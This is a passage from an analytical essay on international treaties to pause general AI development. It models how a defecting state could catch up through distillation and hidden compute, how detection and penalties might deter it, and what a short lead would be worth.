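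Smaller copies score worse, especially on hard problems. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 79.8% on AIME, a harder contest. A copy with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 72.6%. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH but only 28.9% on AIME.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs for a model with broad abilities by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten. Distilled models may do better on familiar tests than in ordinary use. A follower that wants an agent probably also has to do its own reinforcement learning, because the model needs practice at acting and recovering from its own mistakes.

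American companies and agencies describe distillation as a large part of how Chinese developers keep up. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says companies normally use distillation on their own models, but competitors can use it to gain abilities with a fraction of the time and money. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as R1's smaller copies needed.

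In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, distillation from closed American models contributed relatively little, at most, to Moonshot's Kimi K3. It credits Moonshot with scaling up familiar ingredients such as data, algorithms and practice environments.

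The public evidence doesn't settle this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but neither Anthropic's figures nor those from the agencies measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Moonshot's K3 scores highly on many different tests, so copying probably doesn't explain most of its ability, but a few billion well-chosen tokens of another model's output could still have saved Moonshot months of work.

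### When there is nothing new to copy

All of these lags describe followers chasing a leader that keeps moving. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Published figures almost always give the first. If a treaty stopped general development, the second would matter more, because even a slow follower can catch a leader that has stopped moving.

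A defector could start with whatever open models existed when the treaty was signed. If the treaty had been signed on December 3, 2026, the defector would have had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index Raschka used, while the best public closed model scored 368.

The lagging state might narrow the remaining gap without exceeding the Scher draft's limits on training. It could collect answers for years from the chatbots that the draft leaves in service. Training a model the size of Kimi K2 on 100 billion tokens of those answers would take about

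6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

That is a fifth of the draft's threshold for banning further training of an existing model. The run's size alone would not break the ban, though inspectors might still object to its purpose.

The leader can protect part of its advantage by withholding its best models. Distilling a model requires access to its outputs, so if the leader had unreleased models when it signed, the lagging state could copy them only by stealing them.

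Once the defector had caught up with the old frontier, it would have to find better methods by itself. Today a follower can skip many failed experiments because the leader's products and papers show which ideas worked, but the defector would have to run such experiments itself. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to make more of the new discoveries, as Google did with the transformer and OpenAI with reasoning models, although it also credits DeepSeek with clever ways of saving compute.

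How much the defector would slow down depends on how much distillation helps, which is disputed. If the American agencies are right, China's present lag of a few months understates how far behind it would be without American models to learn from. If Interconnects is right, Moonshot could continue almost as before. The leader would also have nobody to copy when it restarted, but it would lose less because leaders gain less from copying.

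A looser treaty would leave the lagging state more to copy. Under Aguirre's caps, for example, it could keep learning from the leader's newest passive models, at least about knowledge and reasoning, so it would be only a few months behind in those areas when a contest over agents began.

The leader's own experts might meanwhile forget how to build general models. Similarly, when the United States set out to refurbish a nuclear warhead in the 2000s, it found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, one of the materials. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, officials had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

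AI companies would probably lose less than that. They could keep their code and the records of past training runs, and their old models could help new engineers understand both. If the treaty had worked, an engineer who returned after ten years would also find that the field had hardly changed. But the most useful records are private, so they would help the companies that had built the best general models before the treaty. A state that took the lead in narrow tools after the treaty might have none of these records.

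The defector can also choose when to start. It could move its experts back from tool projects and let them practise on small models for a year before the breach, while the leader's experts were still working on radiology tools. This advantage would shrink if the treaty had a fixed end date. Finke points out that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare for faster development, so the leader's experts might already be practising too.

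After the breach, the leader could start copying the defector. If the defector's agents did something new, the leader would know that it was possible and could try to work out how, hire away the engineers or steal the model. If the defector sold access to its agents, the leader could also train on their outputs. The defector could make this harder by keeping its agents secret, but then it couldn't sell them, and it could use them only for work that would not reveal them.

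## Who would reach general agents first after a defection?

A defector gets a head start, but a leader with more chips or better research tools can work faster. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these advantages trade off. Suppose the defector needs T months to build a general agent. The leader begins its own project D months later and works k times as fast, so it finishes in month D + T/k. The leader arrives first if

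D < T(1 − 1/k)

If the defector needs 24 months, the leader can afford these delays:

| Leader's speed (k) | Break-even delay | An advantage of roughly this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 3.1 months | A very good narrow tool for AI research |
| 1.25 | 4.8 months | The same tool and a fifth more compute |
| 2 | 12 months | General agents doing research, as at Anthropic |
| 3 | 16 months | Nine times the compute |
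| 4 | 18 months | Nine times the compute and better coding agents |

The last column uses the earlier estimates for research tools and compute, with research speed growing as the square root of compute. It also treats the lagging state as having nothing comparable, which favors the leader.

Finished tools such as protein predictors leave k at 1, so a leader with only these tools loses if it starts even a day late. If most of the few hundred people who can train general models work for the lagging state, k could fall below 1, and the leader would lose even if both started on the same day.

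The leader may also have less work left to do. If the treaty let it keep large passive models that the defector lacked, and building those models was half the work of building general agents, the leader could start up to 12 months after the defector, work at the same speed, and still reach general agents first.

Speed matters less when the job is short. If both states already have passive general models and the defector needs only two months to turn them into agents, a leader working three times as fast must start within 40 days of the defector to finish first. The closer a treaty lets its members come to general agents, the more the outcome depends on who starts first. But a leader at least as fast as the defector will finish behind it by no more than the leader's delay in starting. For example, if the job takes the defector 24 months, and the leader works 1.25 times as fast (k = 1.25) but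 starts eight months later, the defector's agents arrive 3.2 months before the leader's.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

Unlike this arithmetic, Gan's model includes copying and lets both states' speeds change. Its setting comes from *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's detailed recommendation that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries agree to pause general AI, but one of them may secretly continue.

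The model puts each country's AI on a single scale. At 0, AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader going at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the follower's monthly progress is

a + δG

where a is what it achieves through its own research, G is the gap between it and the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month through diffusion.

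If the leader stops, all of the follower's progress goes into closing the gap. Closing a small piece of it, dG, takes dG/(a + δG) months. Adding up the pieces from the starting gap, G₀, down to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) × ln((a + δG₀)/a) = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here u = δG₀/a, which compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower is six months behind, so it has been advancing by about 16.7 units a month to keep pace. If 13.3 of those units come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, δ is 0.133 and u is about 3.9. The formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months, twice the original lag. The follower closes 69 units in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31, because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks.

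In Gan's full calibration, research also speeds up over time. Compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, and research capacity grows with its square root. The follower again starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. The gap in capability stays the same while both countries comply, but a breach that starts later succeeds sooner:

| When the follower starts cheating | Time to reach the leader's frozen level |
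|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After one year | 8.61 months |
| After two years | 5.74 months |

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are assumptions, which the AI Futures Project chose as plausible values. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the simple version of the model, with the same catch-up time, diffusion's share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

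### Ahead of the old frontier, but second to the finish

A follower that defects from a pause can overtake the paused leader and still not reach general agents first. Gan considers a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader observes all of it. The follower passes the leader's old level after a year, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6.

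The follower slows down once it is in front because it has nobody to copy. Its own research runs at 13.1% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability, which is the pace that 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. The leader's compute has kept growing, so the leader makes in 3.6 months the progress that would have taken 18 months at the start.

Such a follower is far weaker than China, which has about a ninth of America's compute. The table applies the paper's equations to stronger followers. Each starts six months behind, and only the first copies anything.

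| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Passes the leader's old level | Reaches the top of the scale | Longest delay after which the leader still finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, plus copying (Gan's case) | Month 12 | Month 48 | 46 months |
| A ninth | Month 11 | Month 35 | 30 months |
| A quarter | Month 8 | Month 29 | 21 months |
| Equal | Month 4.4 | Month 20 | 4.4 months |

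How long the leader could wait and still finish first depends heavily on the ratio of compute when the treaty fails. With nine times the follower's compute, it could wait two and a half years, which is a very long time for a national AI project to go unnoticed. If it waited three years, the follower would finish before the leader restarted. With equal compute, the leader would have to restart within 4.4 months.

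These delays are probably too long for a tools-only agreement. Both countries in the model begin with AI that can do most machine-learning engineering. Two states that had built only narrow tools for ten years would have to rebuild that ability first, though a defector could recover some of it by copying old open models. The leader's compute might also not grow during the treaty, which would remove much of the benefit of waiting. But doubling the length of a full-speed run to 36 months hardly changes how fast a follower catches up. After a two-year pause, the follower needs 5.80 months instead of 5.74.

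### Adding narrow tools to the model

Gan's scale cannot represent a state that is excellent at face recognition but mediocre at general AI. A lead in narrow tools could enter the model if the tools sped up AI research, which would increase the leader's pace, or if they were themselves general models, which would start the leader further up the scale.

If two states are level in general AI and compute, but one has narrow tools that make its progress 1.15 times as fast, then by the paper's equations that state could respond to the other's defection about four months late and still finish first. That is slightly longer than the simple formula allows, because the state's compute grows while it waits. A few months could be enough if inspectors are good, but a large lead in chips would give much more time.

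If the leader's tools do neither, the two states are equals in the model, however far apart they are in medicine or surveillance, which is the best case for the lagging state. The state that cheats first then finishes first, but its lead shrinks along the way. By the paper's equations, a six-month head start becomes a lead of only about 2.4 months at the finish, because the later starter has more compute at every stage of the work.

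### How soon the leader would notice

The leader's delay is the time it takes to discover the breach plus the time it takes to act. Discovery depends heavily on the size of the secret project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is a data centre's most distinctive feature from above, and a small data centre looks much like any other building.

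In the earlier example, 10,000 chips took 289 days to train an agent using 10²⁶ FLOP. A defector could therefore do the final training run in a building that satellites could barely detect. It could also spread its experiments over several smaller sites. Every improvement in efficiency would let it use a smaller building.

Sales records would only narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, inspectors would only have to look for chips made before states signed, and those would gradually become outdated. But the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding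 hidden ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining inspections with infrared images, supplier documents and social media posts about construction. Inspectors using these methods would still struggle to find a well-guarded site that was underwater or otherwise hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that states obey limits on research, some of them aimed at secret projects, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on finding buildings.

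Estimates of how much computing power a state could hide are very uncertain. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, which accompanies *AI 2040*, quotes a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of discovery. That is nearly as much as all of China has today, though the scenario is set in a world with many more chips.

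A hidden start can undermine an agreement even if the other side always finds out in the end. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that have agreed to develop AI at a pace g, expressed as a fraction of full speed. Each sees the other's progress only after a lag of L months. A company that secretly switches to full speed gains

L(1 − g)

before its rival can react. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and the lag is six months, the cheat gains the equivalent of three months' work. The lead then lasts, because both companies have the same top speed. In the terms of the first calculation, this is the case where k is 1. A faster rival would wear the lead down.

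The longest lag at which an agreement can hold depends on how dangerous it is to race. When the risk of disaster is low, the agreement fails at any lag because each company prefers to race. At moderate risk, it holds only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. At high risk, it can hold at any lag, since neither company wants to run ahead of safety whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though governments care about more than profits, which drive the companies' choices in the model.

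Detection doesn't have to be very good to deter a breach. In Gan's worked example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a breach that nobody answers is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. With a 32% chance that the other side finds out in time, cheating is worth

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than complying. Breaches would still succeed about two times in three if anyone tried them. Gan chose these values for illustration, and a government that thought a race less dangerous would need a much higher chance of being caught.

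### A leader that does not race back

Discovering a breach helps only if the leader responds. In the worked example, a country whose rival is already cheating gets 1.0 from joining the race and 0.6 from waiting, so it joins. But Gan also tries the higher risks from the scenario. There, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, while a three-year pause that both sides keep has a 2.3% chance. At those risks, the leader would rather fall behind than race, and a follower that understood this could cheat without fearing a response. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of pause, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

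A leader that never responds to a defection will come second whatever its advantages, so the lagging state could reach general agents first even if a lead in narrow tools converts well into a lead in building them. The lagging state would need to be reckless, or at least less afraid of catastrophe than its rival. This resembles the Subversion case in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

A willing leader also needs time to restart. With Gan's baseline costs, the two countries can sustain their agreement for 18.9 months if either can restart at once. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than they gain from cooperating. They can sustain it for only 14.8 months if restarting takes one month, and 10.9 months if it takes two.

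The design of the treaty affects this delay. In *Part III* of their work on chips that enforce agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare treaties that only check what members do with treaties that build the rules into the chips. Under the first kind, both sides could switch their chips to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Under the second, a state that got around the controls could advance while its rival's chips were still restricted. Built-in rules would make cheating harder but could also make the leader slower to respond.

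The leader doesn't have to race if it can slow the defector down. Brundage's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a series of penalties with clear triggers, from tariffs and visa bans to cutting off chip supplies, switching off chips remotely and, in extreme cases, threatening military action.

Modest interference with a defector can matter more than a modest advantage in research. Suppose the defector needs 24 months to build general agents, and the leader works 1.25 times as fast but discovers the breach after six months. If the leader only starts its own project, it finishes in month 25.2 and loses by about a month. If it also halves the defector's speed, the defector's remaining 18 months of work take 36, and the leader wins by nearly 17 months.

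Interference could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state that expected superintelligence to give its rival a decisive military advantage would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. It might limit the attack to conventional or cyber weapons to try to avoid nuclear retaliation. In the race after a defection, the lagging state would have the same reason to attack if it saw the leader pulling ahead.

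Narrow tools could help the leader here even if they did not help to build agents. Better software for analysing satellite images would shorten the time to detection. Better hacking tools could delay the defector's training runs, and better missile defences could make the defector's threats less convincing. In the first calculation, such tools leave k unchanged but reduce D and increase T. A government that asked only whether its rival's tools would help to build agents would overlook these uses.

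### What a few months in front are worth

In Gan's case where the leader waits three years, the follower stays ahead for about 26 months. By the paper's equations, the leader retakes first place only around month 38. When the leader restarts, the follower is as far beyond the old frontier as the leader would have moved in ten months at full speed. Whether the breach succeeded depends on what the follower could do with that lead before losing it.

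Katzke and Futerman argue that the first state to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military power grew extremely quickly and its AI undermined nuclear deterrence by removing other states' ability to retaliate. If its power grew gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene before the improvements became decisive.

James Fearon doubts that AI will meet the second condition. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that destroying every nuclear weapon a rival owns would require an enormous number of things to go right in an operation that nobody can fully test. The rival could use decoys, choose its moves at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. A nuclear-armed state could therefore survive even if it reached general agents long after the first state did.

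If Fearon is right, a short lead is worth less to the defector and a long lead is worth less to the leader. A lagging state with nuclear weapons could defect, finish second and still be safe from invasion. It would then want prosperity and influence, and might get much of both with agents slightly worse than its rival's. States without nuclear weapons have less protection and more reason to fear either outcome.

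Governments might not share Fearon's confidence. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do. A government that wrongly thought a six-month lead would be decisive might break a treaty to get one, or attack a rival to keep the rival from getting one.

The length of a decisive lead also determines whether equally matched countries can have an agreement. In Gan's model, each country has to consider how quickly a secret project could build such a lead, and growing compute shortens that time every month. If the lead has to equal 12 months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause, a project that began a year into the pause would need about seven months to gain it, and one that began after two years would need less than four.

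| Lead needed for a decisive advantage | How long an agreement between equals can last |
|---|---|
| 6 months | It can't start |
| 9 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | 12.4 months |
| 18 months | 22.8 months |

By comparison, the agreement in the main example, where the follower is six months behind, lasts 18.9 months. These durations depend on the same illustrative payoffs as before, so the direction of the difference is more informative than the exact numbers. If a lead in tools doesn't help in building agents, a tools-only agreement is effectively between equals once compute is similar, which makes it one of the hardest to sustain.

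### Defecting with poor odds

A lagging state might break the treaty even if it expected to lose the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave when they are behind. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each player running a company that was developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

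From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 units, far more than anyone could earn in a round. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The preregistered predictions failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

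The result about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis done after the experiment. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when first-round choices were excluded. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern seemed to reverse, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. The experiment is therefore suggestive at best, and online players with small sums at stake are a poor guide to how a government would behave.

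The players' response to each other was clearer. When a player had chosen Safe and the opponent Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high as after both had chosen Safe. A leader that behaved this way would probably respond to a defection by racing, even if waiting were wiser.

A losing state can also have a rational reason to gamble. In Aarne and Petrie's model of defection, cheating pays if

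W × (1 − c) × p > 1

where W is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that a state wins if it defects first. The value of the treaty is 1, and losing is worth nothing. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state needs a 74% chance of winning before it defects. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection would keep the chance close to 50%.

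But the model assumes that the treaty is equally valuable to both sides. A state that was falling behind in medicine, industry and defence might value it at only 0.6. With the other figures unchanged, that state would defect if its chance of winning was above 44%. At a value of 0.3, the threshold would fall to 22%. As the leader pulls further ahead in narrow tools, it therefore needs a larger advantage in building agents to deter its rival, unless it shares enough of the tools' benefits to make the treaty worth keeping.
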